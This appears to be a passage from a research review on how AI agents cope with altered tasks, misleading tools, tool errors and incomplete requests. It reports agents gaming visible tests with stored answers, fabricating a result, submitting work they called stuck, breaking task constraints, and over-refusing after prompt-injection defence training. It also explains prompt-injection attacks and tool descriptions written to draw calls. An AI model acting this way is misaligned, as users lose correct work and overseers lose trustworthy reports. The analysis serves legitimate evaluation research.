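A builder sees only two examples, but it also gets a written requirement that covers what the held-out cases test. In one PDF example, the agent must translate a partly scanned document into Chinese. In a held-out case, it must translate a two-column paper into Japanese, and one paragraph of the paper continues onto the next page. Under the requirement, the agent must accept different languages and recover the reading order of every page, so a customer could reasonably expect both translations to work.

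The score a good builder could reach is less certain. Wang and colleagues based the creation tasks on existing open-source agents but added capabilities to make them harder, and they report no score for a human builder or a reference solution. Some of the rebuilt agents did well, scoring 81.2 on answering questions about documents and 70.0 on database analysis. Two examples and a requirement can therefore be enough for at least some tasks, although the same model built and graded these agents.

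Two other benchmarks do have reference solutions. In *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), builders create customer-service agents from a company's records and sometimes by questioning a simulated client. The evaluation cases are hidden, so builders must write their own tests. The best builder, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 23.9% of the evaluation conversations, while an agent written by experts passed 82.2%. Builders often repeated their misunderstandings of the job in their tests, which may also limit how much it helps to tell builders to test in AgentSWE. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI-built agents rarely matched human-designed ones, even though builders could repeatedly check their scores on a development set.

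*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 30 programming tasks, with an average of 59 visible tests per task. The visible tests check features separately, while the held-out tests combine them. A reference program for each task passes both sets. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the held-out ones. In an extreme case, Codex wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests. The search procedure compared versions only by their visible-test scores, so it chose this program over an earlier, genuine compiler that had passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests.

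Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 for a database program, but increased it by 25 points for the compiler. The small number of examples therefore can't fully explain the gap in AgentSWE, though better-chosen examples might reduce it on some tasks.

### Grading by a language model

GPT-5.6 Sol graded the creation tasks in AgentSWE's main comparison and was also one of the builders. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash graded the editing tasks, where two of the builders were other DeepSeek models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that such overlaps can bias grading even when the rubric is objective. When an answer failed a criterion, some models were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark the criterion as met if the answer was their own.

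The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In *GAUGE* (2026), model graders largely agreed on how to rank agents, but one scored them about 0.8 points lower than another on a seven-point scale, and a Claude grader favoured Claude agents. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of responses to cyberattacks, model grades correlated at 0.96 with a human expert's, and no grader noticeably favoured models from its own family. AgentSWE includes no comparison with human grades, so its exact scores are uncertain.

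Biased grading could easily change the ranking of the builders. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro tied on editing under a DeepSeek grader, and a small preference could create or break a tie. Chance could also change the ranking, since the main comparison built each agent only once. When GPT-5.6 Sol made the same edit to a tutoring agent three times, the results scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

Grading is much less likely to explain the gap itself. A grader equally strict on all cases would not produce a drop from above 90 to 9.9. More than half of the creation runs with execution records scored zero under fixed rules, without a model's judgement. The optimization tasks use their original benchmarks' scoring and also show larger gains on visible cases than on new ones. SpecBench finds a gap using only automated tests.

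## Reworded requests, misleading tool descriptions and tool errors

Most changes an agent encounters in ordinary use are smaller than a disguised repository or a tool that has stopped working. A user makes a typo or phrases a request differently, a tool's description overstates what the tool can do, or a server takes too long to respond. Studies disagree about how much harm these changes do. One finds that rewording does little harm and tool errors do serious harm, while another finds nearly the reverse. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as a failure.

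### Twenty-two changes to 199 tasks

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 kinds of change to 199 tasks from five existing tests of tool use. In each single-turn task, the agent reads a request and a short list of tools and has to produce the right call. A program checks the tool's name and arguments. The researchers tested 20 models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's o4-mini.

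The changes fall into four groups. The table gives an example of each, with the average drop in accuracy across the 21 models, calculated from the study's results.

| What changes | Example | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A user asks for a "gene mutaiton" | 3 points |
| Choice of tools | A second tool has the same name as the right one but no description | 15 points |
| Information about tools | A tool with "_Budget" in its name costs more than the alternative | 41 points |
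| Result of the first call | The tool times out | 29 points |

Zhou and colleagues tied each kind of change to a bug report from real agent software or to a published study. For 18 of the 22 kinds they found a report that matches directly, and for the other four they relied on related problems. Some of the reports concern the software rather than the model's choices. In one, OpenAI's agent software froze when two servers offered tools with the same name, whereas the benchmark tests whether a model can choose between two such tools.

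Larger models scored higher on the unchanged tasks, but their scores did not reliably fall less on the changed ones. After tool errors, for example, Qwen3-8B lost 29 points, Qwen3-14B lost 25 and Qwen3-32B lost 38.

### Typos and paraphrases

The wording group combines four changes with different effects. Typos lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points. Paraphrasing the request lowered most models' scores by less than 4 points, and paraphrasing the descriptions of tools or their parameters made almost no difference. The overall figure of under 5% is an average of all four, so it understates the effect of typos.

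Some of the typo failures may not be the agent's fault. The researchers told the model that inserted the typos to leave names alone, but a later check found a request with a patient's name misspelled as "Jonh" and a doctor's as "Smmith". An agent that copies these spellings into an appointment form has followed the request, but its call doesn't match the answer key.

An earlier study, *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025), found a much larger effect from paraphrasing. Rewording 200 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, one of the five tests that Zhou and colleagues drew on, lowered nine models' scores by 8% to 19%. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, fell from 96.5% to 82.5%.

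Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70% to 90% of the errors came from argument values that did not match the answer key. For example, one request about the humidity in "Miami,Florida" was reworded to say "Miami,FL". The agents passed "Miami, FL", which is correct, but the key accepted only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". The researchers conclude that most of the drop reflects a weakness in the scoring. If 70% to 90% of Llama 3.1 70B's lost points were mismatches of this kind, the real loss would be about 1 to 4 points, in line with AgentRobustBench.

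The two studies also paraphrased differently. Zhou and colleagues told their rewriting model to keep every place, name, number and date unchanged. Many of Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's paraphrases changed how a place or name was written, which causes problems for exact matching. So the results are compatible, and neither shows that a new sentence structure often makes an agent choose the wrong tool.

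Adding related tools to the list caused a smaller but more genuine problem. When Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor roughly doubled the average list, from 2.7 tools to 5.6, scores fell by 1% to 8%. One agent, asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League, called a new tool that returned the whole league table instead of the tool that would have returned the club's position. In AgentRobustBench, adding similar tools lowered scores by 4 to 13 points.

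### A cheap-sounding tool that costs more

Misleading information about tools produced the largest drops in AgentRobustBench. In the basic version, the user asks for a cheap option, and the tool list contains the right tool and a near copy. The copy has "_Budget" in its name, but its description gives a higher cost. A second version does the same with speed. In two more versions, the copy's name has a neutral ending, "_1".

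In the tasks about cost, the average drop was 35 points when the ending of the copy's name sounded cheap and 25 points when it was neutral. This difference is good evidence that some agents trust a name over a description, as they did in the experiments with renamed tools. O4-mini showed no sign of this. It was right 61% of the time with the cheap-sounding name and 55% with the neutral one.

The remaining two versions produce the most extreme results, but their scoring is questionable. One task asks for the capital of Brazil, and the original list includes a tool called "country_info.capital". The altered list keeps that tool and adds "cou_info.cap", which becomes the only answer scored as correct. A model called the original tool with the right argument, and the program marked it wrong. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias towards a clear name, since it ignored the new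 tool's description. But the request as printed mentions neither cost nor speed, so the model had no obvious reason to look for another tool.

No model scored above 22% on either of these versions. Excluding both versions, the average drop for misleading information is 31 points instead of 41, and o4-mini's is 13 instead of 33. The drop is still large for most of the smaller models. Part of it may come from a different mix of tasks, because the researchers could apply these changes to only some of the 199 tasks but compared the results with scores on all 199.

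### Descriptions that attract calls

A description can also influence which tool an agent chooses when two tools do the same thing. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, took tasks that needed one tool and added a copy of that tool. They edited the description of one of the two and counted how often a model used each correctly.

The models tended to prefer the tool listed first. When both descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B used the first in 76.7% and never used the second. The researchers therefore ran every test in both orders. The table shows the results of three edits, with the edited tool's figure first. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because a model may call both tools.

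| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is the most effective and should be called whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| The tool is actively maintained | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| Google developed the tool | 66.7% / 46.5% | 37.4% / 37.6% |

With both models, combining several edits to a tool's description gave it more than 11 times as many correct uses as its unedited copy. GPT-4.1 responded to nearly every kind of claim, but Qwen2.5-7B did not respond to famous names or user numbers. Faghih and colleagues then tested ten models, which on average used tools with a claim of effectiveness or priority 81.8% of the time, compared with 7.3% for the unedited copies.

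These figures measure a preference that did not hurt performance. The tools were identical, so the models completed about as many tasks whichever one they chose. A person with no other information might also pick the tool described as better. The preference becomes harmful when that description is false, or when a developer writes it to draw calls away from a better tool, because the model cannot check it independently.

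Changing only the tone of a description had little effect in the test of ten models. They picked tools with a professional tone 46.6% of the time, against 44.0% for the alternative, and tools with a casual tone 46.5% of the time, against 43.9%. This agrees with AgentRobustBench, where paraphrasing descriptions hardly affected accuracy. The edits with the largest effects added new claims, so they were not paraphrases, although Zhou and colleagues cite the tenfold difference in usage as evidence that paraphrasing a description changes which tool a model picks.

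### What counts as recovering from an error

To test how agents handle tool errors, Zhou and colleagues made the agent's first call fail and gave it one more turn. The agent got full credit if it made the correct call on that turn and none if it gave up or made a wrong call. The table shows the drop in accuracy for each kind of error, in percentage points.

| First call returns | Average of 21 models | o4-mini |
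|---|---|---|
| An unreadable response | 14 | 4 |
| A timeout | 15 | 9 |
| A server error | 23 | 10 |
| A response in an unexpected format | 30 | 19 |
| A notice of too many requests | 43 | 64 |
| A rejection of the login credentials | 49 | 61 |

In Zhou and colleagues' detailed results, o4-mini usually recovered from a timeout but almost never from rejected credentials. These results don't support their claim that the kind of error matters little compared with the choice of model.

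For the last two errors, repeating the call may be wrong. According to the credentials error message, the credentials are invalid or expired, so the same call would normally fail again, and a sensible agent might report the problem to the user. After too many requests, an agent should usually wait. The benchmark counts both reporting the problem and waiting as failures. On the other four errors, o4-mini's average drop was 10 points, compared with 28 on all six.

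Some models did give up too easily. In one task, a user asked for a bank balance and supplied an access token. After a timeout, ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B, a small model trained by reinforcement learning to use tools, asked the user for the token again instead of repeating the call. The normal version of this task shows another limit of the scoring. The model wrote the correct call, then made up a balance of $1000 in the same reply, and still received full credit because the program checks only the call.

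Imitation training especially damaged recovery from tool errors. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct made the correct call after 37% of errors. The version trained by reinforcement learning did so after 32%, and the version trained by imitation after only 2%, although the imitation-trained version scored 60% on the unchanged tasks. Lv and colleagues found a similar loss in their imitation-trained agent, which rarely switched to another tool after a failed call, whereas in this test the agent only had to repeat the same call.

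### Newer models in longer tasks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two sets of multi-step tasks. One set comes from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, working with files and reasoning. The other consists of 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers used only these 26 because an earlier review had found errors in the rest.

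GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task. In a separate test, the researchers made tools fail at random 20% of the time. They also changed the environment in small ways, for example by renaming parameters or using a different date format. They divided an agent's accuracy under each change by its normal accuracy and capped the result at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% would score 0.9.

Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed and when formats changed. Their scores varied much more under paraphrasing, and the latest models showed only modest improvement. The team repeats this conclusion on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* page and calls the pattern counterintuitive, because agents cope with real technical faults but remain sensitive to how a task is worded.

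This is almost the opposite of AgentRobustBench's result. The two studies have no models in common, so nobody can say exactly how much of the difference comes from the models. The Princeton models are mostly larger and newer, but the tasks and the scoring probably matter as well:

- **More chances to recover.** The Princeton agents could retry or use another tool, and the score depended on whether they completed the task. In AgentRobustBench, the first call always failed and only the next turn counted.
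- **Milder faults.** If 20% of calls fail independently, a call and its retry both fail only 4% of the time. In a variation on Zhou and colleagues' timeout test, the error could return up to three times, and ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B's recovery rate fell from 47.7% to 14.6%.
- **More room for wording to matter.** A single-turn task often has one obvious tool. In a long task, a paraphrase may lead an agent to a different plan, and each later step depends on that plan.

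The Princeton result on paraphrasing comes from only 26 airline tasks, so one task is worth almost four percentage points. Robustness scores are also capped at 1, so chance can push a score below 1 but not above it, and a score slightly below 1 is weak evidence of a problem. The cap applies equally to the tool-fault scores, though, so it doesn't explain why paraphrasing had the larger effect. Rabanser and colleagues also caution that their faults and format changes cover only some of what an agent would meet in use.

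Other tests with multi-step tasks suggest that agents cope well with some degraded tools and badly with others. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), researchers made search and database tools more likely to return nothing. Many of the agents lost less than five percentage points, but Gemini 3 Flash lost 17.8 points on one benchmark and 19.0 on another when it planned one step at a time, compared with 7.8 and 6.5 when it planned the whole task first. Planning one step at a time did not help here, even though seeing each result before choosing the next step should make it easier to recover.

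Larger drops appear when the information given to an agent is incomplete or wrong. *AgentPerturb* (2026) removed useful context, added irrelevant context or made a tool's description inconsistent with how the tool worked. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0 to 47.0 on one benchmark, APEX-Agents, and from 28.0 to 21.4 on another, Toolathlon. GLM-5.1 fell from 56.0 to 33.3 on APEX-Agents and from 24.0 to 18.7 on Toolathlon. Some of these changes would make the task harder for anyone. A programmer would also find a bug harder to fix if someone deleted the stack trace, the record of where the program crashed, from the bug report. The results show that recent models can still lose much of their score when conditions get worse, but they don't show that the agents relied on a shortcut.

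### Training on randomised tools

Engineers who train robots in simulation often vary the lighting, textures, weights and friction at random, so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range the robot has practised in. Zhou and colleagues applied this technique, called domain randomisation, to tools in their method ToolRL-DR.

They started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ToolRL, an existing reinforcement learning recipe that rewards correct tool names and arguments. They replaced the recipe's roughly 4,000 training examples with altered ones, using the 16 kinds of alteration that change only text: wording, choice of tools and information about tools. They left out tool errors so that any improvement in handling them would have to come from transfer.

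The table compares the model trained on altered examples with the public ToolRL model, which used the original ones.

| Test | Untrained model | Original examples | Altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged tasks | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Misleading tool information | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Tool errors | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Training on the altered examples had almost no effect on the unchanged tasks, but it helped with misleading information and tool errors. Zhou and colleagues measure the gap between a model's score on unchanged tasks and its score after tool errors. Training on altered examples closed about 27% of this gap, even though the training data contained no tool errors. Training on the original examples had lowered the model's score after errors by almost five points, so about half of the gain from altered examples restored an ability that the untrained model already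 had.

The researchers suggest that the altered examples made the model more persistent. It failed in 702 cases after a tool error, compared with 808 for the model trained on the original examples. It gave up without making a call in about 240 of those cases, down from 380, and made a wrong call in about 460, up from 428. This fits their explanation, but persistence isn't always desirable. The model also repeated more calls after a message that its credentials were invalid, and the benchmark counts that as an improvement.

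A second model, trained on half original and half altered examples, scored 42.6% after tool errors. The transfer is less likely to have been luck because two separate training runs gave similar results. These results also give no sign that more altered examples lead to more transfer to tool errors.

Zhou and colleagues tested more directly whether training on other changes helps a model handle misleading tool information. They trained one model on altered wording and altered choices of tools, without any misleading information. It scored 23.0% on tasks with misleading information, up from 18.8% for the model trained on the original examples. Another model, trained on a set of the same size that included misleading information, scored 30.3%. All of these experiments used a three-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear how much a larger one would gain.

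### Training against malicious instructions

Safety training can also make an agent too sensitive to wording. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that a tool returns, such as a web page or an email. Developers defend against this by training models on pairs of harmless and malicious examples. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that such training can teach a model the surface wording of attacks instead of what makes them dangerous.

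Researchers tested two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on 97 multi-step tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging. The tasks contained no real attacks, but they added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool results. They ran a separate test with 289 attacks, many of which avoided the usual wording, and 61 harmless technical documents that used security terms in their ordinary sense.

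| Model | Valid first action | Tasks completed | Attacks refused | Harmless documents refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96.9% | 86.6% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B with StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B with SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.9% | 50.5% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B with StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% | 18.0% | 54.5% |
| Mistral 7B with SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% | 6.6% | 36.1% |

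The last two columns provide the best evidence of a shortcut. Both defences made Llama 3 refuse fewer attacks and more harmless documents, as expected if it was responding to familiar words. Removing the security terms from the same documents would test this more directly. The share of attacks refused is a less reliable measure, because an agent that ignores a hidden instruction and continues the user's task has also resisted the attack.

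The failures on the first action have a different explanation, because the agent had not yet received any tool results and could not have been reacting to attack-like phrases in them. Models trained with SecAlign often refused to use tools that the prompt had given them. For example, one was asked to find a report in a folder and replied that it could not access files. Models trained with StruQ mostly produced calls that the harness could not read. The training may have damaged their ability to write calls in the required format, which would be a loss of skill rather than a shortcut.

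Li and Zhao say these early failures start loops that agents cannot recover from. This fits Mistral with SecAlign, which used up its ten steps on 99% of tasks. But Llama 3 with StruQ completed 80.4% of tasks even though fewer than a quarter of its first actions were valid, so most of its runs must have recovered from a bad start.

A third defence, Meta SecAlign, did far less damage. Built on Llama 3.1 8B, it produced a valid first action in 94.8% of tasks and completed 85.6%, and it almost never refused harmless text. It stopped 97% of attacks that tried to remove the model's restrictions, a type that often contains recognisable phrases, but only 47% of plainly worded harmful requests.

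## Requests that leave something out

Unlike reworded requests, many real requests leave out something the agent needs. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to omit what seems obvious to them, even when an agent could reasonably interpret the request in several ways. A request is underspecified if its goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or unstated. The agent can then look for the missing detail, ask the user or guess. If nearly every request in training is complete, an agent may learn the shortcut of never asking. But an agent that hasn't learned this shortcut can still fail because it lacks the missing information.

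### One task in seven versions

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, including setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on website access logs. Each task has a full version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the incomplete versions and the researchers reviewed them. Three tasks show what changes:

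- **Goal.** The full request asks for the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with no goal gives the file's location and some access rules, but nothing to do.
- **Context.** The full request asks for a sales summary and a Word report based on one authoritative source, and shows the format for submitting them. The ambiguous version tells the agent to work out the right context from the available sources. The version with missing context also leaves out the submission tool and the output files.
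- **Constraint.** The full request asks for three possible meeting times and a draft invitation, and it forbids opening protected profiles or "validation packets". The ambiguous version forbids only clearly secret material, while the tool descriptions present the profile and the packet as part of the final submission. The version with the missing constraint drops the ban and tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that appears useful.

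The researchers ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents received no reply to any questions they asked.

### Finished work that breaks a rule

Huang and colleagues score completion and compliance separately, and a run succeeds only if it meets both standards. A run is complete if the agent produced the required output and took the required steps, and compliant if the agent did nothing that the full version forbids.

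A single score for finished work would miss many violations. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash set up a directory's permissions correctly and produced the right file, but according to the log it also opened a private access profile and an audit packet. A single score would also not distinguish an agent that stopped to ask a sensible question from one that broke a rule and failed.

The full version of the request sets the standard for all seven versions, so an agent can break a rule that its version leaves out. The table gives the averages for all models and harnesses.

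| Request | Completion | Compliance | Success | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
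| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

Unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. Some agents stopped to ask what to do, but many stopped without asking. GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness had 141 runs with a missing goal. In 112 of them, the agent broke no rule but left the task unfinished, and it had asked a question in 55 of those 112.

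Unclear context added about 66,600 tokens per run, probably because agents searched and compared more sources. In 75.3% of runs with unclear context, GLM-5.3 in Codex called tools that returned irrelevant material, compared with 1.2% of runs with full requests. Despite the extra work, completion still fell by 51.3 points, almost as much as with unclear goals.

Unclear constraints lowered compliance by 73.0 points but completion by only 2.1, so the work usually looked finished. When the constraint was missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full requests, and every completed run broke a rule. Someone who checked only the output would not have found the violations by repeating the task. In 67.0% of the sets of three runs, the agent finished all three times, but no set had three successful runs (pass^3 was zero).

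### Rankings that change with the request

The models that did best with full requests did worst with incomplete ones. The table shows each model's success rate, averaged over the four harnesses. The full-request figures come from averaging Huang and colleagues' results for each harness.

| Model | Full requests | Incomplete requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% |
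| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.9% | 24.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% |

The top three models were within two points of each other on full requests, so their order means little. On incomplete requests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 11 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked last on full requests but first when the goal was missing.

The best harness depended on the model. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average success on incomplete requests by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses, but GLM-5.3 in NanoBot had the highest success rate of all 20 model-harness combinations, at 30.6%.

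The models' ranking also depended on the measure. When constraints were ambiguous, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's completion rate was 5.0 percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its success rate was 12.7 points lower. A developer who tested only with full requests, or checked only whether runs were completed, could easily choose the wrong system for users who leave things out.

However, these rankings don't directly measure good judgement. An agent that asked a question and waited for a reply never got one, so it normally failed the task, even if asking was the right thing to do.

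### What the questions might have recovered

To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues used each agent's own results on the full version of the same task. For each run,

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

where C is 1 if the agent asked for information or permission and 0 if it did not, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate of the same model and harness in its three full runs. For example, if an agent asked a question and failed, but succeeded in two of its three full runs, the estimate counts its run as 0.67 instead of 0. Runs without a question keep their original result.

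| Request | Runs with a question | Observed success | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The gain was largest when the goal was missing, which is also when agents asked most often. By this estimate, a missing goal would do less harm than an ambiguous one, because agents are more likely to notice it. There was almost no gain when a constraint was missing. An agent that doesn't know a rule exists has little reason to ask about it, and it can continue the work without an answer.

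The estimate assumes that one question brings back every missing detail and that the agent then works as well as if it had received the full request at the start, but neither assumption may hold. An agent that asked only about the output format would be scored as if it had also learned the goal. The estimate also ignores any rule the agent broke before it asked, and the matching estimate of token use omits the tokens spent before the question. The estimate therefore probably overstates how useful the questions would be. But it covers only the questions that agents asked, so an agent that asked more often, or about the right things, might recover more.

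How often an agent asked depended heavily on its harness. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete requests, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw.

### Agents that can ask a user

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, gave agents someone to ask. They took tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests coding. They removed information in three steps:

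1. A language model divides a complete request into small pieces of information. It scores how much the task depends on each piece and how easily an agent could guess it.
2. The model removes one or two pieces. For example, an instruction to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, with an exact colour code, becomes an instruction to change their colour.
3. Agents attempt the shortened request several times. The missing information is "outcome-critical" if every attempt fails, "divergent" if some attempts succeed but the results vary, and "benign" if the agents reliably work it out.

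The researchers discarded requests that had turned into a different but valid task. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that returns everyone has done what the user asked. Huang and colleagues don't describe such a filter, which might have removed some of their tasks with missing constraints.

The final set contains 285 shortened requests. A second language model plays the user. It has the complete request and answers questions about the missing parts. The table shows the results for 100 MCP-Atlas requests. A model passes a request if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

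| Model | Full request | Shortened, no user | Shortened, with user | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The user's answers recovered between 43% and 67% of the loss for these four models. Gemini 3 Pro also improved, from 46% to either 72% or 77% (the study's tables disagree). On TheAgentCompany's tasks, answers added only 4 to 7 points, although GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs. So even with a cooperative user, agents did not always do as well as they had with the full request, although the AM-Bench estimate assumes they would.

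On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked the user for missing details in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% without a user to 91% with one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2's gain may be inflated. Without a user, it failed all 31 requests in the outcome-critical group and solved all 69 others, while Sonnet solved 45% of the same group. This pattern suggests that the researchers used GPT-5.2's own attempts to sort the requests. Some of its 31 failures may therefore have been bad luck, and it might have solved those requests on a second try even without a user.

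The system prompt told the agents that the task might be missing critical information and that they should use the tool to ask for it. These asking rates might be lower without that warning.

Vague wording can do more harm than omitting a detail. In a separate trial with Gemini 3 Flash on TheAgentCompany, the pass rate was 29.6% when the researchers deleted details and 19.2% when they replaced them with phrases such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that such phrases lead agents to make confident assumptions, while a missing detail is easier to notice. In AM-Bench, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, but the ambiguous versions usually kept more of the original information.

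### Missing information or a habit of guessing

In AM-Bench's scheduling task with the missing constraint, an agent may open the validation packet because it was asked to use validation material that appears useful. The full version forbids this, but the agent never sees it. Many people would open the packet too. No agent succeeded in any of the 2,880 runs with a missing constraint, so success rates can't be used to tell careful agents from careless ones.

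When requests stated the rules in full, agents followed them 98.7% of the time. On tasks with both kinds of restricted tool, GLM-5.3 in Codex exposed protected data in none of 99 runs with the full request, 56 with an ambiguous constraint and 98 with a missing one. This is good evidence that users should state their rules, but it is not evidence of a shortcut. The result for ambiguous constraints is a little more suggestive of one, because those agents had at least a warning about secret material, but the tool descriptions still made the forbidden items sound necessary.

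Better evidence of a guessing habit would come from an agent that could see the gap and could have asked, but guessed anyway. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. It tested coding agents on 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository. The environment and the correct action stayed the same, and only the instruction changed. The instructions ranged from naming a unique target to using a phrase such as "the old one", which matched several objects that the agent could find.

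The agents acted in about 71% of runs when the target was unique and 60% when it was least certain. Among the runs where they acted, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time with a unique target, but only 8.6% with the least certain one. The logs show agents picking a plausible object instead of checking which one the user meant. Across all the instructions, agents broke at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, depending on the model and harness. The study's abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs, which overstates how common the problem was.

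Agents sometimes guess even after noticing the problem. In the paired tasks of *AgentAbstain*, 17 models decided correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those where they should stop or ask. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool's result.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five necessary details from each of 300 coding and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking about them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks with full information and 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing, while Claude often did, but in 45% of one class of its failures it wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

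Lack of ability can't fully explain such behaviour, because the same model may ask much more often under other conditions. In Ji and colleagues' tests, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness and 10.5% in OpenCode. They suspect that the Codex harness makes asking an obvious option by providing a tool for it, but they did not test this.

It is harder to show that training created the habit. Trinh and colleagues point out that ordinary tests give a lucky guess the same score as a correct answer obtained by asking. A reward based on such tests therefore gives an agent little reason to ask. A similar reward may explain why agents in Lv and colleagues' sandbox invented answers after fatal errors. Ji and colleagues also suggest that rewards for completing tasks favour acting, but they did not test this either.

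Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B to ask about missing details, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about one, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of missing details it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned more than a list of things to ask about databases. These results don't show that earlier training had taught the model not to ask.

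None of these studies includes the more direct experiment of training two copies of one model, one only on complete requests and the other on a mixture in which asking for missing details sometimes helps. Both copies and the original model would then receive new requests that clearly lack a detail. If the first copy guessed more often than the other two, its training would be the likely cause.

### The cost of asking too often

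An agent that asks about everything would avoid most wrong guesses, but it would be tiresome to use. Suppose an agent guesses right with probability p, a wrong guess takes the user L minutes to repair, and a question takes c minutes to answer. The agent should ask if (1 − p) × L is greater than c. If a repair takes an hour and an answer takes five minutes, an agent with a 90% chance of guessing right should ask, because guessing would lose the user six minutes on average. At 95%, the average loss is three minutes, so the agent should go ahead without asking. If a mistake could delete a company's production database, the agent should ask even when it is almost sure.

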